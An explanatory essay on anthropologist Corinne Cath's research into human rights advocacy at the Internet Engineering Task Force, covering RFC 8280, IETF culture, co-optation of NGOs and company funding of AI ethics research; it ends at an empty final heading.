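# Corinne Cath on civil society's role and limits in technology governance

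## Cath's career and the attempt to bring human rights into internet standards

Corinne Cath is an anthropologist who studies the people who build and govern the internet. Much of her work concerns civil society, meaning NGOs, advocates and other groups outside government and business that act for public interests. She asks what such groups can achieve in technical forums where engineers from large companies do most of the work. Before her doctorate, according to the Women's Media Center, she was a programme officer at ARTICLE 19, a human rights NGO in London, and a policy adviser for the US House of Representatives. She completed her doctorate at the Oxford Internet Institute in 2021. She later worked as vice-president of research at the Open Technology Fund, which supports open source technologies, and as a postdoctoral researcher at Delft, studying cloud computing. She has since returned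 to ARTICLE 19 to lead its Global Team Digital, which handles the NGO's work on technical infrastructure and standards, according to CPDP's *Corinne Cath*, a conference biography. The IETF's *Corinne Cath (Article 19)*, her profile page at the standards body she studied, listed her title as "head of digital" in July 2026.

Her most detailed evidence about civil society comes from that body, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). From 2014, a few advocates tried to persuade its engineers to think about human rights when designing the internet's technical rules. Cath helped write the document that came out of this attempt, then wrote a doctoral thesis about how the engineers received it.

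### Standards and the IETF

A standard, or protocol (Cath uses the two words interchangeably), is a shared technical rule that lets different networks and devices exchange data. *Changing Minds and Machines*, the thesis Cath published under her longer surname (Cath-Speth, 2021), explains the need for standards with the example of streaming a film. The film starts on the servers of a company such as Netflix. A telecoms provider carries it, equipment from Cisco or Huawei routes it, and a firm such as Cloudflare or Akamai may keep a copy close to the viewer so that it loads faster. These companies do not need to know how the others built their machines, as long as they all follow the same rules for packaging, addressing and encrypting the data.

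Many of those rules come from the IETF, a private, industry-led body that dates from 1986 and grew out of the ARPANET, the US government research network from which the internet developed. Its engineers wrote TLS, which encrypts traffic between a browser and a website, and QUIC, a newer protocol for moving data. They also maintain HTTP, which Tim Berners-Lee devised at CERN to transfer web pages. The IETF publishes its standards in a numbered series called Requests for Comments, or RFCs, which had more than 8,500 documents by the time of the thesis. The series also includes non-binding research reports and informational papers, and the advocates' document was to be one of these.

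Most of the IETF's daily work happens on mailing lists that anyone may join and write to. Participants also meet in person three times a year. Apple, Cisco, Cloudflare, Facebook, Google and Huawei have all sent engineers, who work alongside academics, some government staff and a few people from civil society. Most participants come from the United States and Europe, with China next. Cath-Speth estimated that about one in ten participants at a typical in-person meeting are women. The lists are free, but the meetings rotate between Asia, Europe and North America, and the expense of attending was one reason she followed many of them online.

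The IETF decides by "rough consensus". Each working group handles a given topic and has no fixed membership, so it takes no formal votes. Its chairs judge whether the group as a whole has settled on an answer and has addressed objections on their technical merits, though some people may still disagree. At meetings, the chairs sometimes ask those present to hum for or against a proposal, to gauge support without counting people. The companion slogan, "running code", refers to a preference for ideas that somebody has already made to work.

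The IETF cannot make anyone use a standard, even after its participants agree on one. A protocol takes effect when companies build it into their products, and several engineers told Cath-Speth that a proposal is unlikely to succeed if the largest firms do not want it. An NGO therefore has to convince the engineers in the group, and then the companies that would have to implement the result, rather than win a vote.

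### Why NGOs went there

Design choices that look purely technical can determine who sees what about whom. When engineers worked on QUIC, they debated whether to include "spin bits", small signals that let network operators measure delays. Operators wanted them for network monitoring, but the bits reduced users' privacy. A more serious case was WebRTC, a protocol for voice and video calls inside a web page. It sometimes leaked private IP addresses, the numbers that identify a device on a network, and a website that misused the leak could work out who was calling whom. This is a nuisance for most people but can be dangerous for a whistle-blower or a dissident.

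The advocates generalized from such cases. In *Research into Human Rights Protocol Considerations*, an early draft of what became their RFC, ten Oever and Cath (2016) reasoned that as the internet affects more of people's lives, its design affects more of society, and that human rights therefore have a role in its development. This argument shows that design matters, but not how much of a given harm comes from the design and how much from the companies and governments that use it. The advocates conceded in later guidelines that nobody can deduce a protocol's impact from its design alone.

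The IETF also appealed to NGOs for a practical reason. Infrastructure companies are hard for outsiders to get access to, and few legislators ask them to account for themselves. At the IETF, their engineers argue on public mailing lists, where an NGO can reply.

The advocates also had precedents to build on. People from civil liberties organisations had taken part in IETF working groups for about two decades. After Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed the extent of government surveillance in 2013, the IETF agreed on a document that defined pervasive monitoring as an attack on the network. The IETF already had privacy guidelines for protocol designers, which included a list of questions to consider. These became the model for the new proposal, a longer list of questions covering many rights.

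### The making of RFC 8280

*The Technology We Choose to Create*, an article based on the same fieldwork as the thesis, describes two advocates presenting the idea to the IETF in October 2014, while the thesis describes three. The difference may come from who counts as a founder, since the article later describes a core of three people who set up the group: a lawyer who ran a digital rights organisation in Brazil, a technologist at a British freedom of expression NGO, and an American engineer with long IETF experience and a background in communication rights. They wanted to research how standards affect human rights and write guidelines to help engineers limit the damage.

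They took the plan to the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), the IETF's research arm, which studies longer-term questions and does not set standards. Their proposal aimed only for an informational RFC. The group was called Human Rights Protocol Considerations (HRPC), and its first chairs were Avri Doria and Niels ten Oever. Its ties to NGOs were clear from the start. The change log on the IRTF's *Human Rights Protocol Considerations (hrpc)* shows that the group's mailing list used an ARTICLE 19 address until the end of March 2015. The IRTF formally chartered the group that November (*New Research Group chartered*, 2015).

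Cath counted about 75 active participants in HRPC, roughly a third each from industry, NGOs and academia, with a few from government and other internet bodies. The core group numbered 15 to 30 at any one time (15 to 45 in the thesis). Up to 120 people came to HRPC's meetings, and in March 2017 the IETF invited one of HRPC's chairs to speak about human rights at its plenary in Chicago. Many participants were working IETF engineers, so the argument about human rights moved easily from the research arm into the IETF itself.

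*Research into Human Rights Protocol Considerations* (ten Oever and Cath, 2017) was published as RFC 8280 after three years of discussion. It took its definition of human rights from the United Nations' Universal Declaration and combined the group's research with guidelines for protocol designers. *Guidelines for Human Rights Protocol and Architecture Considerations* (Grover and ten Oever, 2024) updated those guidelines. Designers go through a list of questions, each with an explanation and the rights at stake. One question is whether the protocol works well over slow connections. Another is whether its messages contain readable signals that would let a network operator treat some traffic differently. An operator who can tell what kind of content a packet carries can favour one kind over another, which bears on freedom of expression and non-discrimination. The remedy is to encrypt the signal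 or, if it has to stay visible, to document the consequences.

The guidelines do not include set answers to their questions for designers, or a method for balancing a right against speed or cost. They are not binding. Grover and ten Oever state that their document is "not an IETF product and is not a standard", and RFC 8280 had the same informational status.

Cath reports that the advocates had limited success in getting engineers to apply RFC 8280 or accept its account of how protocols affect rights, largely because the engineers thought it too prescriptive. She doesn't say how often it was applied. In July 2026 the IETF listed four later RFCs that cite it, but this is a weak measure of use because engineers can work through its questions without citing it. The advocates' own assessment is stronger evidence, since they had good reason to report progress. In 2024 Grover and ten Oever wrote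 that human rights impact assessments of protocols were still "neither standardized nor implemented".

The advocates had more success with individual flaws. IETF participants already knew about the WebRTC leak, but the advocates gave them a new reason to address it by describing what exposure could mean for people under repressive governments. Cath-Speth credits the advocates with a key role in the updates that partly fixed the problem. She sees the same pattern in the earlier work of civil liberties groups, which often secured individual technical fixes but failed to secure general reviews of a protocol's social effects.

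### How Cath studied the IETF, and from where

The thesis is an ethnography, a study based on spending long periods among the people it describes. Cath says she did her fieldwork from 2017 to 2020. She interviewed 65 people, 35 directly involved in the human rights work and 30 in the IETF more broadly, usually for 60 to 90 minutes. Cath puts the number of IETF meetings she attended at 14, five in person and nine online, but the thesis gives 13, also with five in person. She also followed up to about 20 mailing lists and collected more than 500 documents.

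Cath did much of her observation by making herself useful, taking minutes for working groups and booking dinners for HRPC. On the mailing lists, she sometimes asked questions she knew would irritate people, because provocative messages get the quickest replies there. At first she focused on how senior engineers reacted to the advocates. Partway through, she decided that this repeated the IETF's ranking of whose views count, and she began to follow the advocates just as closely, including to other internet governance events.

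Engineers sometimes told Cath things about human rights in private that contradicted what they had written on the lists, which a reading of the public record alone would have missed. The IRTF awarded the thesis the Applied Networking Research Prize in 2022. In *How can we understand the current and future state of the Internet's architecture?*, Cath (2022) wrote that she believed she was the first to win it for ethnographic work on the IETF, and that she and its engineers do not always agree. The prize rewards new ideas, so it is a sign of interest in her findings more than a check on them.

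Those findings come from one organisation, the IETF. Cath had planned to compare it with ICANN, which administers internet names and numbers, and with the International Telecommunication Union, but lacked the money and time. She kept the IETF partly because it had the longest-running human rights effort and partly because she already had contacts there. She calls the result a situated account, one that belongs to a particular place and period, and does not claim that it is complete or applies everywhere. Her interviewees are anonymous, so readers can't check the interviews as they can the mailing lists and RFCs.

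The thesis also has a less obvious problem in how it divides people into "human rights advocates" and "IETF engineers". Cath-Speth considered where they worked, how they described themselves, and how committed they were to the advocates' aims and to the IETF's customs, some of which she regards as incompatible with those aims. During the research she came to think that supporting privacy and free speech alone did not amount to a broad commitment to human rights, and she reclassified some advocates as engineers. If people are classed as engineers because they lack that broad commitment, the finding that engineers resist human rights follows partly from the definition. The article has less of this problem because it defines an advocate mainly as someone who works for an NGO or claims the label.

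Cath became one of the two penholders of the HRPC document in 2015, as a master's student, and so co-wrote RFC 8280. She then spent a year at an NGO that was active in the IETF. Her thesis acknowledgements describe her co-author, ten Oever, as a former boss and a close friend. Early in the doctorate she chose to remain a penholder because the role let her follow the discussion closely and get comments on the work without having to lead it. Penholders at the IETF and IRTF usually record what a group decides rather than steer it. Seeing an RFC through from start to finish also taught her how these bodies worked. To limit the risks of studying work she was involved in, she disclosed her changes of employer and spent the first year mostly observing. She also kept interviewing after new themes stopped appearing at about the fiftieth conversation, because she feared hearing only from the work's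 supporters or only from its critics.

These precautions help, and she had little to gain from reporting that engineers mostly ignored a document with her name on it. The conflict of interest matters more for her explanation of why they ignored it. Cath-Speth concludes that the rejection had more to do with the IETF's conservative culture than with flaws in the human rights work, and as an author of that work, she is not the best person to compare the two. She also criticises the advocates, and argues that having been one left her less inclined than anyone else involved to take their premises on faith.

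## Why a forum open to everyone can leave advocates without influence

Cath-Speth blames the IETF's culture for the poor reception of RFC 8280, and she starts by distinguishing procedural openness from cultural accessibility. A forum is procedurally open if its formal rules let anyone join, as the IETF's do. It is culturally accessible if its habits and norms let the people who join take part and be heard. She found that the IETF's habits put off many women, people from the Global South and human rights advocates. Advocates who did get a hearing were then hindered by the engineers' beliefs about what a standard is for.

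### Who gets heard

IETF participants argue bluntly, and some take pride in it. The guide for newcomers warns that they "can sometimes be surprisingly direct, sometimes verging on rude". Cath-Speth went to several training sessions where veterans told newcomers not to take this personally, because their colleagues were just passionate. She concluded that the training taught newcomers to tolerate abrasive behaviour rather than object to it. The advocates tried to change the curriculum but met resistance.

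In one exchange, several advocates reviewed a draft about how domain registries, which manage website names, check whether the people registering them comply with local law. The advocates warned that such checks could help governments censor people. An engineer advised the working group to ignore the comments, called them "unhelpful, tendentious and a distraction", and declined to discuss them further. Many advocates come from policy circles where people are expected to be diplomatic, and one told Cath-Speth that having to defend their character on a mailing list made them want to stay away.

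One engineer defended the style by saying that the group can't have the arguments it needs if people hold back. Another said the IETF lacks the resources to explain to the whole planet why each idea is bad, so it helps if joining takes some effort. A group that anyone can write to probably does need some kind of filter, but Cath-Speth objects that this one also keeps out technically capable people who don't fit in.

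Cath reports that engineers criticised women for wearing makeup or formal clothes and questioned whether women with children could hold leadership posts. Some participants dismissed efforts to recruit more women by saying, "If they were good, they would be here". An advocate from South-East Asia described applying for a visa a month before every meeting and spending a week gathering the documents. When another woman at her first meeting spoke to women from her region in their shared language, they urged her to switch to English.

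A lot of business also happens over drinks. Participants test new ideas at informal "bar BoFs" (short for "birds of a feather"), and people working on IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system, held a "Scotch BoF" where each person brought a bottle. These evenings build trust between competitors. One interviewee said a Comcast engineer with an urgent problem can phone someone at Verizon for a favour because the two have had beers together. Advocates have little commercial weight, so they need such relationships more than most participants do, but several women found the evenings uncomfortable.

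Everyone at the IETF officially speaks as an individual. This lets engineers disagree with their employers and lowers the companies' risk of competition lawsuits. But an engineer told Cath-Speth that people listen a little more carefully when someone from Cisco talks about routing. The rule also makes it harder to hold companies to their promises, because an engineer who speaks only as an individual does not have to answer for company policy. Several companies had publicly committed to United Nations principles on business and human rights while some of their engineers opposed the human rights work.

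A senior engineer objected that the IETF is by far the most accessible of the standards organisations. Cath-Speth partly agrees, since she could not have done her research at a body that charged high fees or admitted only governments and companies. Her interviews are good evidence that open rules did not give everyone an equal hearing, but they can't show that advocates would have done better elsewhere.

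The IETF has tried to change. It set up a Diversity Design Team in 2013, later adopted anti-harassment procedures, and has an ombuds team to deal with harassment. Cath's 2020 essay for Hackcurio, *What's Wrong with Loud Men Talking Loudly?*, describes good-faith attempts at reform but calls the accountability mechanisms "necessary but insufficient", because they mostly respond to harm that has already happened. In the summer of 2020, two advocates proposed that the IETF stop using terms such as "master" and "slave" in technical documents. The argument on the mailing list became so heated, Cath reports, that the IETF's chair muted it. When Lars Eggert took over as chair in March 2021, he wrote that participants expected "a more professional organisation" and that some feared losing its informality.

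Cath's fieldwork ended in 2020, so it can't show how well these or later reforms have worked. Her book chapter *Send Conservatively, Accept Liberally* (Cath, 2026) still holds that the IETF's confrontational habits disadvantage women and non-commercial participants. She adds that this now matters more for public policy because the European Union increasingly relies on standards bodies to meet its regulatory aims. The chapter shares its title with the thesis chapter on IETF culture and makes much the same case, so it is better evidence of her current view than of how the IETF has changed.

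### Four reasons to say no

Advocates ran into what Cath calls protocol non-prescriptiveness, the engineers' belief that they cannot and should not prescribe how people use their standards. Engineers usually say that the IETF is "not the protocol police". Cath traces the belief through four ideals that engineers often brought up and shows how each became a reason to reject human rights guidance.

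Most of the engineers took connectivity to mean machines reaching other machines. They reasoned that human rights are irrelevant to a protocol that only moves packets of data between computers. The advocates replied that the point was to connect people. In one heated exchange, an engineer insisted that there were no humans in his protocols, and an advocate pointed at him and said that he was the human.

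Permissionless innovation means that anyone can build a new network or service without asking a central authority. Engineers worried that human rights would become such an authority. Cath also sees a drawback in the ideal itself, because it makes nobody in particular responsible for fixing a shared problem. For example, visiting a website used to leak its name in both the request that looks up its address and the opening message of the encrypted connection. An engineer who wanted to fix this recalled, in Cath-Speth, that the people responsible for each leak saw little point in fixing it while the other remained.

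Interoperability, the ability of separate networks to exchange data, depends on their owners choosing to follow the same conventions. One engineer described RFCs as "advice for interoperation", which people can ignore if they accept that their systems might not connect. Another feared that human rights considerations would lead to different rules for different protocols, when everything on the internet has to work together.

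Openness meant freedom from control, both in the network and in the IETF's own procedures. People could also appeal to it to end an argument. When a mailing-list debate about whether protocols are political stalled, an engineer pointed out that the IETF had agreed on its surveillance statement through an open process. Some people thought the statement went too far and others not far enough, he wrote, "so it's probably about right". His reply did not resolve whether protocols are political.

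These objections seem excessive for a non-binding list of questions, and Cath notes that the advocates did not ask for anything that would seriously hamper permissionless innovation. But one of the advocates' main goals was a human rights section in every IETF RFC, so the engineers had some reason to expect more demands. Toker (2017), in *Human Rights Protocol Considerations*, reported that the advocates' work was well received at the IETF's Chicago plenary, but that some people also feared open-ended ethical debates would distract from engineering.

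Nine engineers tested a draft of the guidance on their own work. According to Cath-Speth, all nine found the exercise interesting because it alerted them to social effects they had not expected. They also concluded that most of the human rights problems came from how companies deployed a protocol after it left the IETF. Cath-Speth treats this conclusion as another way of avoiding responsibility, though it could also be true, whatever the engineers' motives were.

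### Did the engineers only pretend to be neutral?

Cath's most serious charge is that engineers feign naivety about the political effects of their designs when somebody criticises them, which she calls engineered innocence. Her main evidence is that many insisted on the mailing lists that protocols were apolitical, but admitted the opposite when she interviewed them. One called the public line a "fig leaf" and added, "we do do politics, we just don't tell anybody".

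The engineers' response to the Snowden leaks is a useful test of this charge. All of Cath-Speth's interviewees said they had already known about American wiretaps, but the scale of the surveillance shocked them. The IETF, which says it does not do politics, took a position against some of the most powerful governments in the world. The document that called pervasive monitoring an attack also said that protocol designers should, where possible, make such monitoring much more expensive or infeasible.

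The IETF was less strict with companies. The domain name system, which looks up the numerical address behind a website's name, sent its requests unencrypted for most of its history. The IETF's new encryption protocols hid these requests from eavesdroppers, but some of the companies handling them could still read them. When Cath-Speth pressed a senior engineer about this, he said that the business model was "out of scope".

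The engineers' response to the Snowden revelations shows that they can take responsibility for a social harm when they want to, so "we are just engineers" can't be their whole reason for declining to address others. But they weren't necessarily pretending. An engineer could sincerely see mass interception as a technical attack that encryption can remedy, and see no technical remedy for the other harms that advocates raised. Engineers can also avoid discussing politics without denying that their work is political. Some interviewees feared that open political debate would split the IETF, as had happened at the World Wide Web Consortium, where a rival group took over part of the work on web standards. Others thought it would invite governments to intervene. Cath-Speth accepts that some engineers sincerely believe in neutrality but doesn't say how many, so the charge of pretense is convincing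 for some of her interviewees but unproven for the IETF as a whole.

Her other term, "reluctant responsibility", describes engineers who guard against a few harms, especially government surveillance, and leave responsibility for other harms to the companies and people who use their protocols. Using the term doesn't require a claim about the engineers' motives.

The engineers also had a good case for restraint. Human rights can conflict, and one engineer argued that choosing between them is a political decision rather than a technical one. Another worried about claiming "authority that we really don't have" and causing unintended consequences or conflicts with the law. Cath-Speth calls their reluctance partly "sensible", because the IETF is an elite, relatively unaccountable group of mostly corporate engineers, badly placed to make decisions for billions of people. She answers that they make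 such decisions anyway. This is a strong reply to engineers who claim to have no influence, but a weaker reason to give them a wider mandate. Asking them to write down a protocol's likely effects seems easier to defend than asking them to decide which right should take priority.

### The right to bear arms, in a password protocol

Even asking engineers to write down a protocol's effects on human rights can go wrong. *Secure Password Ciphersuites for Transport Layer Security (TLS)* (Harkins, 2019) describes a way to set up an encrypted connection with a simple password instead of the certificates that websites normally use to prove who they are. The document, RFC 8492, has a section on human rights, as the advocates had wanted. But in that section Harkins calls the right to protect oneself the most fundamental human right, gives the right to keep and bear arms as an example, and says people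 can use the protocol as arms against "criminals, governments, lawyers, etc."

Cath-Speth calls this the first IETF RFC with a human rights section. She takes it as a sign that engineers reinterpret human rights to suit an American idea of liberty, since the advocates based their work on the Universal Declaration, which includes no right to bear arms. She also says that some engineers invoked rights outside the Declaration to show that human rights had no place in the IETF. It is hard to tell whether Harkins, who worked for HP Enterprise, was serious or mocking.

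The example is weaker because RFC 8492 is an "Independent Submission", a type of RFC that authors can publish without the IETF's consensus. It shows what one engineer wrote, but is little evidence of what the others believed. Only a few RFCs had a human rights section at all, so Cath-Speth goes too far when she writes that people have mainly used RFC 8280 for purposes its authors did not intend, such as pro-gun advocacy. The episode does expose a weakness in the advocates' plan, which is that a human rights section can contain almost anything if anyone can write one and nobody has to check it against the Declaration.

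### What 33 years of emails show

Northeastern University's *Human Rights in the Internet Engineering Task Force* examined opinion more broadly, using all 3,377 emails in the public IETF archive from 1992 to early 2025 that contained the term "human rights". The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, score each email 1 if it supported integrating human rights into standards, −1 if it opposed this, and 0 if it was neutral or irrelevant.

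They found a new group of people joining the discussion from about 2013. Many had addresses ending in .org, which suggests they worked for NGOs or similar organisations. On the mailing list of the advocates' research group, HRPC, accounts that first appeared in 2013 or later had an average score of 0.54, compared with 0.16 for older accounts. On the IETF's general discussion list, the newer accounts averaged 0.13 and the older ones 0.18. The researchers concluded that the new supporters had limited success in spreading their views to the wider community.

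This fits Cath's account of advocates who made little headway outside their own group, but people on the general list seem lukewarm rather than hostile. An average near zero could also result from fierce arguments between supporters and opponents, or from many irrelevant emails. Senders with .com addresses, who mostly write from company or personal accounts, showed some movement, with the older ones averaging 0.05 and the newer ones 0.26. The Northeastern University study found, however, that the type of address was not a statistically significant predictor of support, so these differences call for caution. The study also leaves out emails that discuss privacy or censorship without using the words "human rights", and it can't explain why people held their views.

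### The dispute with Mueller and Badiei

In *Requiem for a Dream*, Cath's critics Mueller and Badiei (2019) challenge attempts to advance human rights through protocol design. In the abstract, they call human rights "primarily a political and institutional accomplishment" and warn against oversimplifying the relationship between technology and society. A protocol may hide a dissident's messages, for example, but it can't stop the police from arresting the dissident. As Cath summarises their argument, the advocates' work at the IETF was futile because it relied on technological determinism, the idea that a technology's design decides its effects on society.

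Cath replies that they blame the advocates and mention the IETF's culture only briefly. She thinks the advocates, far from chasing a dream, followed the IETF's rules and habits so closely that they could not challenge the beliefs behind them. Ten Oever, in a piece for the Ford Foundation, also blames a culture that is "effectively dismissive" of changes in the public interest, but he co-wrote RFC 8280 with Cath, so he is not an independent source.

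Cath-Speth does, however, criticise the advocates' approach as tech-essentialist, meaning that it treats technology as the main place where social change is made. They assumed that protocols designed with human rights in mind would protect those rights online, and that engineers already shared most of their values. They also did little to engage regulators, public buyers of technology and the companies that put protocols into use. The criticism also applies to her own earlier work, in which she and Floridi argued in 2017 for designing standards around human rights principles.

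After this concession, both sides can be right, because they are partly answering different questions. Cath explains why engineers did not adopt the guidance, while Mueller and Badiei doubt that adopting it would have achieved much. The nine engineers who tested the draft made a point similar to Mueller and Badiei's when they said that most harm comes from deployment. But the partial repair of the WebRTC leak, a design change that reduced a risk, is a reason not to call all such work futile.

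In *The Would-Be Technocracy*, Badiei and Fidler (2021) called for studying protocols in the context of their use instead of assuming that design determines the outcome. By then Cath was also arguing that advocates had to deal with the laws, markets and politics around a protocol. But she still thought the IETF was worth the effort, and wrote in her earlier article that she was "not yet willing to write off human rights advocacy" there.

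## Co-optation, legitimacy and company money

Cath has written about three risks for civil society groups that take part in technology governance. The first is co-optation, in which a group that sets out to change an institution comes to serve the institution's aims or speak in its terms. Her best evidence concerns this risk, as she found that working at the IETF changed what advocates asked for. The second is that NGOs can lend a forum legitimacy, because their presence makes its decisions look more acceptable whether or not they influenced them. The third is that people who depend on a company's money may avoid the criticism it would least like to hear.

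### How the advocates adapted

A funder influenced the advocates' agenda before any engineer objected to it. One founder of the HRPC group worked for a freedom of expression NGO, and Cath-Speth reports that the NGO's US government grant for work on protocols and human rights paid for starting the group. Partly because of the grant's requirements, the early work concentrated on freedom of expression, freedom of association and access to information. This focus suited many engineers, who liked rights that protect people from government interference. One said he thought about human rights as "a freaking Yankee to the core".

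Some engineers then pushed the advocates to widen the list, arguing that rights depend on one another and that the group had cherry-picked a few. Several told Cath-Speth that an engineering organisation should weigh values "in a neutral way", which to them meant considering every right. The advocates agreed to use the whole Universal Declaration and the two main UN treaties based on it. But international human rights law mainly binds governments, and several engineers now argued that it did not apply to the IETF, which was not a separate legal entity at the time.

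The advocates also recast their demands in engineering terms. One recalled telling an engineer that human rights involved trade-offs, and that the values he already considered might have to shift to make room for others. Another called their position "a classic Catch-22". Engineers would listen to technical language, but the more the advocates used it, the harder it became to raise openly political questions.

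They followed the IETF's procedures just as closely. The research arm has looser rules for publishing RFCs, but the advocates adopted the IETF's stricter ones because they feared their work would otherwise look less rigorous. They modelled their work on the privacy guidelines, which are optional and which few engineers apply, and so implied that human rights reviews were optional too. "Playing by the book", one advocate said, "got us nowhere". A mandatory review might not have achieved much more, though. Every IETF standard must include a section on security, and Cath-Speth notes that these sections are often brief and perfunctory.

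Because the advocates had little influence, they needed alliances with corporate engineers, which one interviewee called a "necessary evil". Some companies had a public-interest mandate and were natural partners. Most of the other alliances were temporary and covered a single issue. The advocates admitted that they could change a protocol only when the change also suited the IETF's commercial participants. "Everyone loves latency wins", one of them said, meaning shorter delays, but it was much harder to make corporate engineers care about rights. Proposals that the advocates could present as improving privacy or speed had a chance, while other concerns usually got little attention.

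Cath-Speth found that this dependence made the advocates hesitant to question whether the IETF should regulate itself or to propose radical changes to its culture. Even so, they tried to change the newcomer training, and two of them challenged the terms "master" and "slave".

Their persistence also led to fixes for data leaks, like the one in WebRTC, and for faulty encryption schemes. HRPC gave researchers and NGO staff who were new to the subject a place to start and mentors, and it brought views into the IETF that its mostly corporate participants rarely raised. Cath-Speth places the overall strategy among those that make, in the scholar Ben Green's phrase, "improvements in the local vicinity of the status quo".

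The advocates' own admissions are good evidence that they adapted, because they had no reason to exaggerate their dependence on companies. Cath-Speth's further claim that adapting hindered them more than anything else is harder to support. She doesn't compare them with advocates who refused to adapt, and engineers who found even their adapted advocacy too political would hardly have welcomed a bolder version. The engineers also widened the advocates' agenda before rejecting it, so the IETF didn't simply narrow their aims. Still, it seems to have changed the advocates' agenda more than they changed its protocols.

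Internet scholars also use "co-optation" to mean the political use of infrastructure. For example, a government might press a domain name company to take a website offline because of its content. The internet governance scholars Laura DeNardis and Francesca Musiani describe such cases as the use of infrastructure for purposes beyond its original technical and policy functions. Cath-Speth objects that political ideas shaped those functions from the beginning, so they were never purely technical. She worries that scholars who accept the distinction between technical functions and political uses will struggle to criticise engineers who use it to rule human rights out of scope. Her warning is fair, but scholars can say that designers never intended a particular use without assuming that the design was neutral.

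### Do NGOs lend legitimacy to unequal forums?

Powerful participants can benefit from the presence of NGOs even if the NGOs never change their demands. Carr (2015), in *Power Plays in Global Internet Governance*, argues this about "multi-stakeholder" governance, in which governments, companies and civil society make rules together. She draws on Antonio Gramsci, the Italian Marxist thinker, who saw winning consent as an important form of power. In her account, the US government and large American companies built internet governance around their own interests and promoted it in the language of freedom and openness, so anyone who opposes the model seems to oppose those values. Civil society helps the model by giving the impression of consultation "without generating any significant friction".

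Carr cites several pieces of evidence that civil society is weak. DeNardis and the political scientist Mark Raymond had listed 44 internet governance tasks, and civil society was not the main institution responsible for any of them. In 2014 Brazil hosted NetMundial, a global meeting on internet governance, in response to the Snowden leaks. Civil society groups at the meeting pressed for net neutrality, the principle that network operators should treat all traffic equally, and felt they had made no progress.

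She also doubts how well these groups represent the public. More than two-thirds of the 60 organisations at a civil society planning meeting for NetMundial came from the West or from Brazil, the host country. Many of the others were local chapters of NGOs with Western funding. International meetings are expensive, so attendees are usually well-funded groups that promote a particular agenda, often human rights.

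This evidence supports the claim that civil society has little power, but it is weaker evidence that its participation confers legitimacy. To establish that, Carr would need to show that governments or the public accepted decisions more readily because NGOs had taken part. She mostly infers it from powerful participants' continued praise for a model in which civil society achieves so little.

According to Cath-Speth, DeNardis studied public-interest representatives at the IETF before the human rights group existed, and concluded in 2014 that civil society's participation does not give such bodies more legitimacy. DeNardis also thought this participation had limited impact because it does not scale and companies fund it.

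Carr and DeNardis could each be right about different forums. An international summit that claims to speak for everyone affected by the internet would look less legitimate if no NGOs came. The IETF's legitimacy depends more on producing protocols that work and that companies choose to adopt. Its engineers, many of whom avoided open talk of politics, had little reason to see human rights advocates as good publicity.

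Cath-Speth likewise writes that legitimation was not the problem in her case. She agrees with Carr that unequal power threatens the main benefit of an open forum, civil society's ability to join the conversation. But she thinks the damage at the IETF came from how far the advocates had to adapt to be heard. Her interviews support this view for people inside the IETF, but legitimation mostly influences outsiders. Cath-Speth complains that academics and policymakers treat the IETF as a model of open governance, and the presence of human rights groups could strengthen that reputation. She did not study whether it does.

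Even if Carr is right, NGOs shouldn't necessarily leave. *Criteria of meaningful stakeholder inclusion in internet governance* accepts that scepticism is justified, because it is very difficult to give everyone affected by a policy a balanced say in it. But it finds little alternative to trying, since internet rules so often have effects across borders. Carr herself wants civil society to have a more representative role and more influence.

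### Who sets the agenda for AI?

Cath had worried about legitimation before she finished her thesis, but her concern then was with companies. In her 2018 paper *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, which introduced a journal issue on the law and ethics of AI, she asked who sets the agenda for governing AI, what cultural logic that agenda contains, and who benefits from it. At the time, companies were publishing their own AI principles and helping to develop regulation, directly and through lobbying.

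One of her examples was the expert group that the European Commission appointed to help carry out its AI strategy. Almost half of the 52 members seemed to come from industry, though some affiliations were unclear. Another 17 came from universities and only four from civil society. Cath also noted that people often justify the industry's close involvement in policy by saying AI is too complicated for outsiders to understand. She warned against "legitimising private-sector led norm development" and thought the debate should also cover binding regulation and advertising-based business models, not just voluntary ethics codes.

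She added that she was not dismissing the industry's work and thought much could be learned from it. The imbalance in numbers is obvious, but we can't tell from it who decided what the group recommended. Her own research on the IETF is a reason for caution, because advocates had a seat there and still had little influence. Four more seats for civil society might have changed little if companies had still decided which questions were worth asking.

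### Company money in AI ethics research

Many university researchers, who may seem better placed to ask those questions, depend on the same companies. In *Economies of Virtue*, Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues (2022) trace this largely to cuts in public funding, which push academics towards industry grants. The editors include themselves in the problem, admitting they were under pressure to attract funding and knew AI ethics was "eminently fundable". Their collection began with a grant of 9,000 Australian dollars from a publicly supported academy.

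In *Your Thoughts for a Penny?*, a chapter in the collection, Cath and Keyes describe how company money affected them as doctoral students. They write that some critics try to improve AI within the existing rules, for example by making an algorithm fairer, while others question the business models and the distribution of power behind the technology. Companies are more likely to fund the first group.

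Cath started her doctorate in 2016 and joined several projects for large social media companies, including work on the ethics of using AI to moderate content. She valued the chance to see how these companies made decisions. But when she suggested looking at their business models, which relied on collecting user data, senior researchers on her own side were often the first to object. They said the company would never give up its "golden goose". When she asked whether the grant agreement ruled out such criticism, they replied that the money came with no conditions and they could say what they wanted, but that they would not tell the company to change its business model.

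Cath concluded that companies influence research mainly by choosing whom to fund. They look for academics whose interests already fit their own. The money makes those academics and their questions more prominent, so a company can steer a field without asking anyone to change a result.

Os Keyes had a different experience. In 2019 they won a Microsoft fellowship that paid their tuition and salary for three years and left them free to choose their research. Keyes firmly opposes facial recognition, and testified to the Washington state legislature that it needed regulation. Microsoft argued against regulation at the same hearing, saying it could deal with the technology's biases itself by involving experts from marginalised communities, or, as Keyes put it, "people like me". Microsoft's lawyer did not know who Keyes was, but Keyes saw that a company can point to the critics it funds as a sign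 that it is already solving the problem.

Cath and Keyes write that "critique does not avoid complicity", meaning that a critic can be sincere, and even right, and still be useful to the company that funds them. Keyes also noticed that the fellowship brought access to internships and new colleagues at Microsoft, which left less time for the communities that had motivated the research.

Both stories are recollections, and Cath and Keyes say that they combined several experiences to write them. Cath doesn't name the companies, and neither story compares funded researchers with similar unfunded ones. Her story is good evidence that researchers can avoid a subject even when no clause forbids it, but weaker evidence of why they do. The senior academics may have feared losing the grant, or simply thought the advice would be useless. Keyes's story counts against the cruder worry that funding buys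 silence, since Keyes testified against their own funder's position.

### Who can afford to refuse?

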